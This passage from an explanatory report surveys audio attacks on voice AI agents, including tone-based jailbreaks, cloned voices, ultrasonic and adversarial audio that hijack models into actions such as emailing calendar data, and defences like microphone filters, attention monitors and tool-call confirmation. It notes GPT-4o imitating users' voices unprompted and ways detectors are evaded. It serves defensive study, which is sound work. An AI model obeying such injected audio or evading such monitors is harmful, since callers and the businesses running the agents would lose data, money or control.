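None of these teams sent the speech over a phone line. Qian and Li played some recordings from a smartphone one metre away in a quiet room, and the attack still worked, but less often. Tone should survive a call better than adversarial audio does. For example, a narrowband call removes the 120 Hz fundamental of a deep voice but keeps the harmonics at 360, 480 and 600 Hz, and their spacing still reveals the pitch. Pace and rhythm also get through. PJ-Break did not depend on differences in average loudness, so automatic gain control might not stop it.

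A bigger gap for businesses is that all these tests used requests for harmful content. A bank's agent is more likely to face a distressed caller who wants it to skip an identity check or waive a fee. The tested models had no business rules to break, so these results don't show how often such a caller would succeed.

### Choosing the speaker and the delivery separately

Cloning software can combine one person's voice with someone else's words. *Hello, It's Me* (2021) distinguishes text-to-speech, where the attacker types the words, from voice conversion, where the attacker says them and the software replaces the voice. According to *Overview of Speaker Modeling and Its Applications* (2024), a short recording of the target is enough to make an accurate copy.

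*MOSS-TTSD* (2026) describes a synthesiser in which a language model generates tokens that represent the speech. A decoder then turns these tokens into sound, guided by other tokens taken from a recording of the target speaker. With a different recording, the synthesiser produces the same words in a different voice.

A recording conveys a speaker's delivery as well as their identity. NVIDIA describes the voice sample for PersonaPlex, its conversational model, as capturing vocal characteristics, speaking style and prosody. A clone made from a calm voicemail greeting may therefore sound calm. To control delivery separately, the attacker needs a synthesiser that also accepts an instruction such as "frightened", or a voice converter that preserves the attacker's own delivery. The software used for StyleBreak accepts a written description of the voice along with a reference recording. Feng and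 colleagues used the same software to produce six emotions from one speaker, and their listeners confirmed the results.

A cloned voice helps an attacker when a person or a system trusts that voice. Some companies verify callers by voice, and *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) lists both attacks on such checks and phone fraud in which criminals impersonate trusted people. A cloned voice has much less influence on the language model. In a plain cascade, the model never receives the voice. An end-to-end model does, but it usually has no recording of the customer to compare it with, and its developer may have trained it not to identify people by voice. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that training raised the share of speaker-identification requests that the model correctly refused from 83% to 98%.

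The general type of voice may affect a model's responses more than the speaker's identity. In the StyleBreak tests, attacks in elderly voices succeeded 13.3 percentage points more often than those in children's voices, and attacks in male voices 8.3 points more often than those in female voices. PJ-Break's success with commanding speech may therefore be partly due to its male speaker. OpenAI, by contrast, found no overall difference in GPT-4o's safety behaviour across a varied set of 27 English voices and three of its own, but acknowledged that its synthetic test speech might miss the effects of intonation.

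Delivery might persuade the model, but it does not help an attacker pass a voice check and could make passing harder. Many speaker-recognition models rely mainly on timbre and pitch range and make little use of rhythm. A cloned voice could probably speak faster and still match, but panic changes the pitch and might weaken the match. If the system checks the voice only at the start of the call, an attacker could avoid this problem by sounding distressed later. None of the studies discussed here tested a cloned voice and persuasive delivery together on an agent with tools.

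### Whether a caller can change the agent's voice

OpenAI found during testing in 2024 that GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. The Decoder describes a case in which the model shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice like the user's. One network processes both incoming and outgoing audio, so the model predicts its own speech partly from the user's. The user's speech may then act like the reference recording in a voice-cloning system, although OpenAI did not establish the cause of the imitation.

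OpenAI trained the model to use a few approved voices and added a classifier that compares the output with the selected voice while the model is speaking. If they don't match, the system ends the conversation. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4% of its alarms in English were false. The perfect detection rate is hard to interpret because the system card doesn't give the number of samples. Because the classifier checks who the voice sounds like, it would probably miss a change from a calm to an angry tone in the approved voice.

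There is little later evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that testers tried impersonation and altered audio, and that the models complied with the company's voice-cloning policies even before further safety work. It gives no figures for how often the models drifted towards a user's voice.

A model's voice can also drift without an attacker. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran 90 simulated conversations of up to ten minutes with each of four models that listen and speak at the same time, and compared each model's voice with how it sounded in the first minute. Moshi and PersonaPlex drifted gradually, Raon-SpeechChat changed mostly in the last two or three minutes, and MiniCPM-o 4.5 stayed fairly stable. *Moshi* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, described its voice as consistent,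 but for conversations of about five minutes.

This drift looks more like a breakdown than imitation. In the final minute, a recogniser's transcript of the speech from PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat bore almost no relation to the text they were supposed to speak. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether the models' voices moved closer to the simulated caller's. A direct test would be to run the same conversation with two different callers and check whether the agent's voice moved towards each caller's.

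Callers can already influence an agent's manner by design. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) says that GPT-Realtime-2 can speak empathetically when a user is frustrated and cheerfully when it confirms a successful action. *SteerDuplex* (2026) treats adapting to the sound of the user's speech as an ability to measure and improve. A caller who pretends to be upset may therefore get a gentler voice.

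That matters more when the agent speaks in the cloned voice of a real person, such as a doctor or a company's chief executive. A caller could try to provoke a mocking or intimate tone and publish the recording. In a cascade, the synthesiser receives only text and a fixed voice, so the caller's audio cannot alter the voice directly. The language model may still choose words or style instructions that change the manner. An end-to-end agent does not separate the caller's audio from speech generation in this way. None of the published tests discussed here measured whether an attacker could use sound to change the voice or manner of an agent with a cloned voice.

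## Detecting and limiting these attacks

Defenders can intervene at the caller's microphone, at the model, or at the point where the agent is about to act. The best published detection rates come from detectors at the microphone, which a company running a phone agent does not control. At the model, most detectors miss many attacks or raise too many false alarms. Most checks on the agent's actions do not detect attacks, but some still work after an attack on the model has succeeded.

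### Keeping ultrasound out of the microphone

A phone's low-pass filter comes after the stage that turns ultrasound into speech. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *MetaGuardian*, put a filter in front of that stage. Theirs is a 3D-printed resin attachment for the microphone opening, with no electronics. It contains small cavities, each of which absorbs sound near its own resonant frequency:

f₀ = v / (4(h + r))

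Here v is the speed of sound, h the depth of the cavity and r the radius of its neck. To absorb 25 kHz, h + r must be about 3.4 mm. One cavity absorbs a band only 1 to 2 kHz wide, so covering 16 to 40 kHz would take about 13 of them. Ning and colleagues needed only three because they placed the cavities 0.1 mm apart, which makes them interact and widens the band each one absorbs.

The researchers tested the filter attachment on nine phones and smart speakers, including an iPhone 16 Pro and a Pixel 8 Pro, against ultrasonic attacks at 18, 25 and 40 kHz. No attack succeeded at its longest range, and more than 93% failed at half a metre. The devices still recognised every ordinary command. The long-range result slightly overstates the filter's effect, because the researchers credited it with every failed attack, and one of the three attacks fails half the time at that distance without the filter.

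Ning and colleagues warn that an attacker could defeat a fixed-band filter by changing frequency. One gap is above 40 kHz, since ordinary microphones picked up a trace of BackDoor's tones at 45 and 50 kHz. The attachment may also interfere with features that rely on ultrasound, such as gesture recognition. A separate cavity boosts sound from 2 to 4 kHz to disrupt adversarial audio, and more than 97% of those attacks failed, even from 10 cm. The researchers used five existing attacks, none designed to overcome the attachment, so an attacker who accounted for the boost when optimising the audio might do better.

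Liu, Zhu and colleagues, who developed the SUAD attack, which sends commands through tabletops, also designed a defence that jams ultrasonic commands. The phone's own loudspeaker continuously plays a faint disruptive sound on an 18 kHz carrier. During an attack, the microphone's nonlinearity mixes this sound with the attacker's carrier and shifts it down in frequency, so that it overlaps the recovered command. Without an attack there is no second carrier, so ordinary speech should stay clear. The jamming blocked more than 98% of attacks of three ultrasonic types from 50 cm, and spoken commands still worked.

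The square law does not fully explain these results. It predicts a jamming sound at the difference between the two carriers, which is 3 kHz for an attack at 21 kHz but 22 kHz for one at 40 kHz, far outside the speech band. Yet Liu, Zhu and colleagues report that the defence worked slightly better as the attacker's carrier rose. They did not test an attacker who knew about the jamming. The phone also has to play its own carrier all the time, at a frequency some children can hear.

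### Traces in the recording

Other defences examine the microphone's output instead of changing the microphone. DolphinAttack reports that a voice recovered from ultrasound differs from an ordinary recording between 500 and 1,000 Hz. The researchers trained a classifier on 15 properties of the sound, using ten recordings of synthetic voices saying "Hey Siri". They tested it on 14 more, and it correctly sorted all seven attacks and all seven ordinary recordings. The test shows that the idea is feasible but was too small to measure its accuracy well, because a detector that missed a third of all attacks would still catch seven out of seven about 6% of the time.

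Roy, Shen and colleagues based their detector on the part of the m² distortion that falls below 50 Hz. They also checked whether the energy there follows the voice, because the amount of energy alone is unreliable. Fans, air conditioners and wind also produce low-frequency sound, and an attacker can turn the signal down. A voice's pitch and its overtones each occupy a band roughly 20 Hz wide. Squaring shifts all these bands to between 0 and 20 Hz, where they add up, so the energy there, unlike fan noise, rises and falls with the speech.

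The third measurement compares the peaks of the waveform with its troughs. Because m² is never negative, it pushes the waveform upwards. For a single tone at full modulation, once the steady voltage is removed, the peaks reach 2.5 units above zero and the troughs 1.5 units below. In ordinary speech the two are usually closer to equal.

An attacker can add noise to break the link between the low frequencies and the voice, but the noise adds energy where a genuine recording has little. Roy and his co-authors tried 4,000 disguised commands while developing the detector, 500 of them carefully designed. On 12 hours of recordings, the detector reached 97% precision (the share of alarms that were real attacks) and 98% recall (the share of attacks it caught), including attacks altered to evade it. They could not prove that every disguise would fail.

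*EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) reports that a later team showed how to conceal all three traces. It also reports that the difference between peaks and troughs was a usable sign on a Galaxy S6 Edge+ but not on an iPhone 4s or SE. Ning and colleagues repeated the measurements on newer phones, recording one ultrasonic command 30 times on each, and combined the results into a simple score of their own. The scores for the iPhone 14 Pro, Xiaomi 14 and Pixel 8 Pro made the attack look genuine. Because the team did not rebuild the original classifier, this is evidence that the traces vary between phones, but it does not measure how often the original detector would fail.

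### Comparing several microphones

EarArray avoids this dependence on the microphone by using the way sound travels around an object. At 500 Hz a sound wave is about 69 cm long and bends easily around a smart speaker 10 cm wide, so microphones on all sides receive it at similar strength. At 25 kHz the wave is only 1.4 cm long and the speaker's body blocks much of it, so the microphone facing the attacker records a much stronger voice than the one at the back. The air also absorbs ultrasound faster than speech. EarArray measures how much the strength varies between microphones and how similar their recordings are, and a classifier uses these measurements to decide whether the voice came from ultrasound.

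The detection system built by Zhang, Ji and colleagues was right about 99% of the time. The paper's other headline figure, 97.89%, is the system's accuracy in identifying the attacker's direction, to the nearest quarter of a circle, in the worst of the four quarters. They tested the system on devices they built themselves, a cylinder with five microphones and a phone-sized box with three, because commercial products did not give them each microphone's signal separately. Accuracy on the phone-sized box was at least 96.8%.

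Hiding the transmitter behind an object or reflecting the sound off a wall hardly helped the attacker. Placing two transmitters on opposite sides of the device, at equal distances, worked better because each reached the side that the device shielded from the other. EarArray caught 85.7% of attacks that used this arrangement. Roy and his co-authors had tried a similar comparison in 2018 but abandoned it after evading it in the same way.

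### What a phone agent's operator can use

A detector could also look for the ultrasound and check whether its loudness follows the recovered voice. This requires a recording that still contains the ultrasound. Two of the three devices that Ling and colleagues used for Sirens' Whisper had filtered it out, so even software on the caller's phone may have no ultrasound to compare with the voice.

The operator of a phone agent is in a worse position, as the table shows for a traditional call.

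| Defence | What it needs | What the operator has |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGuardian | an attachment on the caller's microphone | no control over it |
| SUAD's jamming | the caller's phone playing sound at 18 kHz | no control over it |
| EarArray | separate signals from three or more microphones | one combined signal |
| Matching voice to ultrasound | the original ultrasound | nothing above 4 kHz |
| Roy and colleagues' detector | energy below 50 Hz | very little below 300 Hz |
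| DolphinAttack's classifier | differences from 500 to 1,000 Hz | this band, altered by the codec |

Only the last of these uses frequencies that a phone line carries well, and it has the weakest evidence. An operator receives calls from thousands of phone models through several codecs, and the classifier's 14 test recordings don't show how it would perform across that variety. Part of the difference between the waveform's peaks and troughs might also survive the call, but the line's filters delay some frequencies more than others, which can reduce that difference.

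A company whose customers call through its own app has more options, because the app can request wider-bandwidth audio and examine it before compression. But the phone may already have filtered the audio and combined the signals from its microphones. Phone makers could build in most of these defences, though they would not bear the loss when someone hijacks a call to a bank.

Liu, Li and colleagues, who tested disguised instructions on 11 models, built a defence that splits a recording into a main voice and a second sound. It blocks the audio if the second sound is loud enough, comes from a different speaker and contains meaningful words. The defence does not need a stored sample of the user's voice. Separating voices needs only one channel of ordinary sound, so an operator could do it on a phone call.

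Averaged over the models, the defence reduced the success rate of simulated DolphinAttack commands from 82% to 34%, and that of foreign-language instructions from 72% to 29%. It worked much better against another simulated high-frequency attack, reducing the rate from 71% to 2%. False alarms varied with the background noise, occurring in at most 1.5% of recordings with traffic, bus, station or park noise, but in 14% with cafeteria noise and 35% with the sound of a small meeting. Someone calling from a busy kitchen or an open-plan office might trigger it repeatedly.

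Liu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that replaying the user's own voice, or cloning it well, weakens the defence. Another problem on a call is that a plain ultrasonic command works best while the caller is silent, when there is no overlapping voice to compare it with. An operator could compare it with the caller's earlier speech instead, but then handing the phone to a spouse would also trigger an alarm.

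### Warnings, self-checks and signs inside the model

Chen and colleagues tried several defences against AudioHijack, their attack that alters a recording to control how a model begins its answer. The easiest to apply was a warning in the prompt, with examples of a normal answer and a hijacked one. On Voxtral Mini, the warning lowered the success rate by less than 7 percentage points for four of the six behaviours and by more for the other two, refusals and phishing links, even though the attack was not designed to overcome it. A written instruction to ignore the altered sound has little influence once that sound controls the answer.

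They then asked the model to compare its own answer with the user's request and report any mismatch. This caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary answers. It did best on openly malicious answers and almost never caught attacks that made the model refuse a request or claim that it could not process the audio, since those answers look like normal failures.

Another test hid some of the audio tokens from the model and measured how much its output changed. The idea was that adversarial audio is fragile, so removing a piece should disturb its effect more than it disturbs ordinary speech. The measure was

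D = Σ (p − q) · ln(p/q)

where p and q are the probabilities of each possible next token before and after masking. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and masking changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. D is then 0.54. If masking changes nothing, D is 0.

Chen and colleagues report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary recording. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Masking scored between 0.71 and 0.85, with higher scores when it hid less of the audio. Even the best setting is poor in practice. With the threshold set to make both kinds of error equally common, the detector would miss 21% of attacks and flag 21% of ordinary recordings. Hiding part of the altered audio often made little difference because the model's confidence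 in it was so high.

WaveGuard did worse, with an AUC below 0.6 for all four distortions tested, which included resampling and filtering. The researchers had to modify it because it relies on transcripts, which an audio-language model may not produce. They compared output probabilities instead, which proved unstable. This version fails against AudioHijack's echo-like changes, but the result is weaker evidence about WaveGuard in front of a cascaded agent's recogniser.

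The most successful method monitored the model's attention. AudioHijack works partly by drawing attention to the recording and away from the user's request. Chen and colleagues subtracted the attention given to the request from that given to the recording, throughout the network, and trained a simple classifier on the differences. It reached a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.93. To test whether an attacker who knew about the classifier could evade it, they made recordings that drew less attention. Precision fell to 0.90 and recall to 0.69, so the classifier missed almost a third of the attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points.

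Attention monitoring requires access to the model's internals, so a business that rents a closed model would depend on the vendor to provide it. The software must also be able to distinguish the request from the material to be processed. It can do this when a user types a question about a meeting recording. On a phone call, however, the caller's request and the hidden command can arrive in the same audio stream, so both the self-check and the attention monitor would need another way to tell them apart.

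Ling and colleagues note that filters examining text for harmful content can reduce jailbreaks, although attackers keep finding ways around them. Such a filter would not catch an attacker's request to cancel an appointment, because the text contains nothing harmful.

### Why a 4% false-alarm rate is too high

Suppose a company receives 100,000 calls, of which 10 are attacks, and runs the self-check on all of them. With a 4% false-alarm rate and a 28% detection rate, the check flags about 4,000 legitimate calls and about three attacks, so roughly one alarm in 1,400 is real. If an employee spends three minutes on each alarm, the company pays for about 200 hours of work to find three attacks and misses the other seven.

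Catching more attacks would not solve this by itself. A detector that caught all 10 attacks with the same false-alarm rate would still raise 400 false alarms for every correct one. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could flag only about one ordinary call in 10,000. None of the studies discussed here tested a detector on enough ordinary calls to show a rate that low.

The attention monitor has the same problem, despite its precision of 0.98. Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test. If half of the test recordings were attacks, the reported figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.9%. On the company's calls, the monitor would then raise about 1,900 false alarms while detecting nine attacks, a precision below 0.5%.

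A weak detector is more useful if the company acts on its alarms only in high-stakes calls. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 calls involve a money transfer, and all 10 attacks are among them. Checking only those calls reduces the false alarms from 4,000 to about 80. The company can also respond mildly, such as by asking an extra question before the transfer, because ending the call on every alarm would cut off legitimate callers. In *VeriGrey* (2026), a study of text-based agents, a detector that stopped the agent whenever it flagged an injection reduced the success rate on ordinary tasks from 85.0% to 50.4%. Even with that detector, the study's own attacks succeeded 21.6% of the time.

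### Checks before the agent acts

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) considers a company that builds on someone else's model and can limit what the model does but not change what it believes. The company's software can inspect each proposed tool call before it runs. The study covers text agents with trustworthy users and excludes attacks through sound. But a tool call has the same form whether the instruction behind it was typed, spoken or hidden in an echo, so the same kind of check can protect a voice agent.

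Chen and colleagues found that a model's requests for confirmation can stop some attacks. One two-step attack tried to make the model list the user's calendar entries and then email them to the attacker. The injected instruction influenced Voxtral Mini in 89% of trials, but the model completed the theft in only 59%, because it often stopped to ask the user before sending the email. The same attack succeeded 83% of the time on Phi-4-Multimodal and 95% on Ultravox. Voxtral Mini was less resistant to single-step attacks, such as downloading a file, which succeeded at least 89% of the time.

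A success rate of 59% is still high, and the protection depended on the misled model generating a request for confirmation. An attacker could try to optimise the sound to prevent that request. The company's software can instead require confirmation regardless of the model's output. It should also write the question from the actual tool call, because a misled model might generate "Shall I confirm your appointment?" alongside a tool call that cancels it.

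Users should preferably answer a confirmation request through another channel, such as a button in the company's app, because a hidden loudspeaker that can inject a command can also inject a "yes", and a recogniser may transcribe background noise as "okay". Confirmation doesn't help when the caller is the attacker, since they will simply agree.

Narrow tool permissions also work against dishonest callers. The most effective defence studied in VeriGrey had a language model list the tools a task needed before the agent started, then blocked all others. This is harder on a phone call, where the task itself arrives as sound. If the model makes the list after hearing a hidden instruction to send an email, it may include email. A clinic can avoid this by setting the list in advance and giving its appointment line no email tool.

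Permissions can also depend on the details of each tool call. *LivePI* (2026), another study of text agents, describes a policy that allows each proposed tool call, blocks it, or holds it for review. The decision depends on the tool, the details of the request, warnings from a detector, and whether untrusted material has entered the session. A clinic could let its agent look up free slots without a check, require confirmation before it cancels one appointment, and block it from cancelling several at once. Almost everything on a phone line is untrusted, so a rule based only on the presence of untrusted material would hold up nearly every tool call.

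Checking identity outside the call addresses a different attack, voice imitation. Liu, Li and colleagues argue that voice recognition is not a firm security boundary because attackers can imitate voices. A login in the company's app, or a call back to the number on file, does not depend on how the caller sounds, so a cloned voice alone would not pass. A code sent by text message is weaker against an attacker who can also command the phone, since the SurfingAttack team got an assistant to read such a code aloud. None of these checks helps if someone else's loudspeaker adds a command to the call after the real customer has logged in.

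A second recogniser can catch some of those commands. Ning and colleagues mention MVP-EARS, a detector that looks for differences between the transcripts of several recognisers. Adversarial audio made for one recogniser often fails on another, so one might transcribe "transfer the money" and the other "what is my balance". For an end-to-end agent, software could compare each proposed action with an independent transcript of the call and hold any action the caller doesn't seem to have requested. The two systems need to differ internally, because two products built on Whisper's encoder could make the same mistake. An attacker who knew both systems could also optimise the sound for both. Ordinary line noise would make the transcripts differ too, causing false alarms as it does with any other detector.

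This comparison does not catch an ultrasonic command, because both recognisers will transcribe the recovered voice correctly. It also misses persuasion through tone, where the transcribed words are exactly what the caller said.

The prompt warning, the self-check and the model's own decision to ask for confirmation all depend on the model's judgement, so they become unreliable if the model has been completely misled. Fixed permissions and spending limits still hold, but they only block actions outside those limits. If an attacker uses a hidden loudspeaker to cancel a genuine customer's single appointment, the identity check and the second recogniser would not detect the attack either. Of the checks described here, only confirmation through a separate channel would reliably give the customer a chance to stop the cancellation, but it would add a step for every honest caller who wants to cancel.

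## What has been shown and seen on real phone systems

An extra confirmation step is worth the inconvenience to honest callers only if someone is likely to attack the line. The evidence for an attack can be at one of four levels. At the first, researchers have made it work only in a laboratory, on devices or open models they control. At the second, they have made it work on a commercial model by uploading a file or using a programming interface. At the third, they have made it work on a commercial service through an actual phone call. At the fourth, criminals have already used it.

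Most of the attacks described so far belong to the first two levels, but three other projects came closer to a telephone agent. In *When Evil Calls* (2022), Liu, Yu and colleagues sent adversarial audio through online meetings. In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023), Kassis and Hengartner played cloned voices to a commercial voice check over the phone. Willie Zhang's August 2026 talk at the DEF CON hacker conference, *For Prompt Injection, Press 1*, described a tool that phones voice agents and tries to talk them into misbehaving.

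| Level | Study | Sound | What it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Zhang and colleagues (DolphinAttack) | ultrasound | phones, a smart speaker, a car |
| Laboratory | Yan and colleagues (SurfingAttack) | ultrasound through a table | phones |
| Laboratory | Sadasivan and colleagues | adversarial noise | an open model |
| Laboratory | Roh and colleagues (CodecAttack) | adversarial audio | open models, as compressed files |
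| Commercial model | Ling and colleagues (Sirens' Whisper) | near-ultrasound | language models, through recordings |
| Commercial model | Chen and colleagues (AudioHijack) | adversarial audio | models from Microsoft and Mistral AI, as files |
| Commercial model | Abdullah and colleagues (Kenansville) | altered speech | speech recognisers, after a mobile call |
| Commercial model | Liu, Yu and colleagues | adversarial audio | speech recognisers, after an online meeting |
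| Real phone call | Kassis and Hengartner | cloned voices | Amazon's voice check |
| Real phone call | Willie Zhang | plain synthetic speech | voice agents |
| Crime | none documented | ultrasound or adversarial noise | phone agents |

In both studies that reached a commercial service by phone, a person listening to the call would have understood every word.

### Adversarial audio in online meetings

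Liu, Yu and colleagues imagined an attacker who joins a meeting under a false name and plays what sounds like a siren or traffic. The noise hides a command for software that transcribes the meeting, or for a smart speaker near another participant's computer. The researchers knew nothing about the recognisers' internals and worked only from the transcripts, with up to 1,500 queries for each sound.

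The researchers tried five meeting services, including Zoom and Microsoft Teams, with recognisers from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. In every combination, all ten sounds produced the intended command. But an attacker has to prepare the sounds for the channel. Six of eight earlier kinds of attack, including CommanderSong, failed in all ten attempts when sent through Zoom. All the new sounds still worked over a connection with 2% packet loss, but only half worked over a very poor one with 6%.

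People heard noise, but at most one of the 95 listeners made out the words in each of the five samples. In the Skype sample, 48% thought they heard someone talking. Competing speech was a bigger obstacle to the attack. When another participant was talking and the attacker stayed quiet enough not to be highlighted as the speaker, Google Assistant recognised the command on the first attempt in only one of ten trials, though it did so within ten attempts in all ten trials.

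The sounds would be harder to send through a telephone line than through a meeting. Reducing the audio to 16,000 samples a second, which removes everything above 8 kHz, stopped all ten sounds. Liu, Yu and colleagues then retrained the sounds for that rate, and nine of the ten worked. They did not test a narrowband call, which removes even more of the audio.

### Cloned voices on a phone line

The earlier study by Kassis and Hengartner used an internet connection instead of a phone call. For the 2023 study, they set up their own line on Amazon Connect, Amazon's call-centre service, and called it through Twilio. They used 474 recordings of synthetic speech that imitated 48 people.

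Voice ID, a check Amazon offered at the time, compared a caller's voice with a stored sample and accepted 69% of the cloned recordings. It did not yet include synthetic speech detection, so an attacker needed only a good clone.

Other companies had such detectors but would not let outsiders test them, so Kassis and Hengartner recorded the calls and tested the recordings on eight open detectors. They also altered the cloned speech to remove signs of synthesis, such as unnaturally empty silences between words. These alterations require no knowledge of the detector. Over the phone, the best detector accepted 1.5% of the plain clones and 6.0% of the altered ones. The other seven accepted 8 to 14% of the plain clones and 22 to 57% of the altered ones.

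Five of the eight detectors accepted more of the altered recordings by phone than through an app, which sends the audio directly. The researchers write that the attack was less successful by phone, but that is true of the best detector, which accepted 11.6% of the altered recordings when it received them directly and fewer by phone. The other seven also accepted more of the plain clones by phone, at least 8% compared with about 2 to 3% directly. The phone line, or the researchers' adjustments to the detectors for phone audio, seems to have made even unaltered clones harder to detect.

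News coverage concentrated on a much higher number. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals can break voice authentication with 99% success rate* repeats a figure that the University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* attributes to "less sophisticated" systems. It comes from audio sent directly, and the researchers calculated it from single attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in six is

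1 − (1 − p)⁶

With p = 0.54 this gives 99%. For the best detector on the phone, where p is 0.06, it gives 31%, and the attacker would still have to pass the voice comparison. Assuming independence also favors the attacker, because a detector that has flagged one clone of a voice will probably flag the next.

Help Net Security also reports a 10% success rate for a single attack on Amazon Connect, rising to over 40% within thirty seconds. These figures are much lower than Voice ID's actual acceptance rate. They closely match the researchers' estimate for Voice ID combined with one of the open detectors, so they probably describe that combination, which Amazon was not selling.

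All these results predate a detector that Amazon added after the researchers reported their findings, and the researchers did not test it. Amazon set 20 May 2026 as the end of support for Voice ID, according to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reports that Amazon referred its customers to Pindrop.

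In February 2023, a Vice reporter used an AI-cloned voice against a real voice-authentication service (IT Brew, 2023).

### Testers who phone the agent

The tool Willie Zhang built speaks its attacks in a synthetic voice, transcribes the agent's answers and searches them for signs of success. It tests whether an agent will reveal its instructions or information about other callers. The abstract gives no success rates, and neither does the press release from his employer, ProCircular (2026), which sells security testing.

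*I Called Your AI Agent and It Told Me Everything*, Cardinale's talk at the RVAsec conference, covers similar live tests. Its description lists keypad tones, manipulated transcription, "audio-layer prompt injection" and persuasion through tone of voice as ways to attack a phone agent, but does not report which of them worked on a commercial one. Cardinale also built a deliberately vulnerable agent for practice, but a successful attack on it would be little evidence that the same attack works on the agents businesses use.

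### Incident records

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented a criminal attack on a phone agent that used ultrasound or adversarial noise. Some records look like exceptions, but they describe something else.

A May 2026 entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants*, is labelled "AI Incident". It describes a demonstration by researchers from China and Singapore, probably AudioHijack, and names no victim. An AI system wrote the explanation for the label, which treats the harm as "realized or highly plausible". Incident counts based on the monitor will therefore include this experiment.

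News headlines can mislead in the same way. *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (Zorz, 2026) describes the tampered recogniser built by Krčo and colleagues. The transfers in that work took place in a simulated bank.

Companies have used hidden sound to track the public. Kingsley (2026), in *Hey Siri, Are You Listening to the Music or Taking Orders?*, reviews about a decade of research and finds documented use on the public only in advertising. In 2016, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warned 12 app developers about code that could listen for inaudible signals in television sound. In 2017, researchers found 234 Android apps that listened for such signals, and found transmitters in 4 of 35 shops they visited. The signals lay between 18 and 20 kHz, so near-ultrasound reaches ordinary phones outside the laboratory. But the apps were designed to detect it, whereas an attacker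 has to get a recogniser to process it as speech.

### What the vendors' claims rest on

Several companies that sell voice agents or protection for them write as if attacks were common. CallSphere, which sells voice agents, cites "red-team data from 4M+ production voice agent calls" in *Voice Agent Jailbreaks 2026* (2026) but provides no dataset, method or link. Red-team data would also come from testers, not criminals. Another CallSphere page includes ultrasonic commands and adversarial audio in a list of tests but gives no results. Teneo, another seller, ranks prompt hacking as the top threat to call centres because agents connect to many other systems. That is a reason to expect damage from a successful attack, but it isn't evidence that one has happened.

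*Zscaler extends AI Guard to inspect audio before tools* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler now checks uploaded recordings for hidden instructions. The article mentions no attack that prompted this. The product uses a speech recogniser, so it should find instructions spoken aloud in a recording, but it could miss adversarial audio made for a different model.

Pindrop, which sells fraud detection to call centres, has a post about DolphinAttack that summarises the original research and its limits but reports no real case. The company has analysed more than a billion calls and would gain from publicising a real case, so this is mild evidence that it has not found one.

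### What call centres report

Call centres report a lot of fraud, mainly by people or software using cloned voices, stolen personal data and a convincing story. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes weaknesses in voice checks as already being used for large-scale financial fraud. Most of the published figures on this fraud come from companies that sell protection against it.

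Pindrop's *The Year Trust Broke* (2026) reports that AI fraud rose by 1,210% during 2025, while other fraud rose by 195%. The figures come from the company's own data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Voice and Virtual Meeting Fraud Surges 1000%+*. Pindrop gives no starting number, so the 1,210% rise could be from 10 cases to 131 or from 10,000 to 131,000.

Pindrop's figures for 2024 are hard to reconcile. Its *2025 Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025) drew on more than 1.2 billion calls from 2023 and 2024. A Pindrop summary of that report gives a 680% rise in "deepfake activity", while *The Year Trust Broke* cites the same report for an 880% rise in deepfake attacks. CXM's *Voice Deepfakes Have Broken the Contact Centre's Oldest Trust Test* (2026) cites it for a rise of more than 1,300% in attempted deepfake fraud, from about one attempt a month to seven a day.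 But an increase from one a month to seven a day, or about 210 a month, would be a rise of about 20,900%. The percentages may measure different things, but a reader can't tell which describes the risk to a particular call centre.

Pindrop's most concrete case is a US healthcare provider that received more than 15,000 fraudulent calls from bots in 2025. The company's researchers heard no signs of synthetic speech, but inferred from script-like commands that software was making the calls. Bots of this kind explore automated menus and check whether stolen data is correct. The provider had over $40 million in "account exposure", which doesn't mean that amount was stolen.

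Two surveys report high rates of voice or deepfake attacks, but neither rate is for attacks on voice agents. Modulate, which sells voice-fraud detection, found in *The State of Voice Based Fraud 2026* that 84% of more than 150 finance and retail leaders had faced "sophisticated voice attacks" in the past year. CXM cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 62% of nearly 300 organisations had experienced a deepfake attack.

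SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports that the FBI, which has no commercial interest in the figures, received 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses from online crime. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the category includes fake profiles, identity documents and videos as well as cloned voices. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That leaves at most $261 million for all other AI fraud, and the published breakdown has no category for phone agents. The FBI thinks the true totals may be higher.

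Callers can manipulate people with little technology. In CX Today's *Inbound Voice Is the New CX Threat Vector*, an executive at the telecoms company TNS says that impostors sometimes easily fool the employees who answer calls. Ross Lazerowitz of Mirage Security told CXM that "Niceness is the weapon". He also called detection software "a Band-Aid on a broken identity process", but his company sells a competing remedy, training staff with simulated impostor calls.

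### Why hide the sound?

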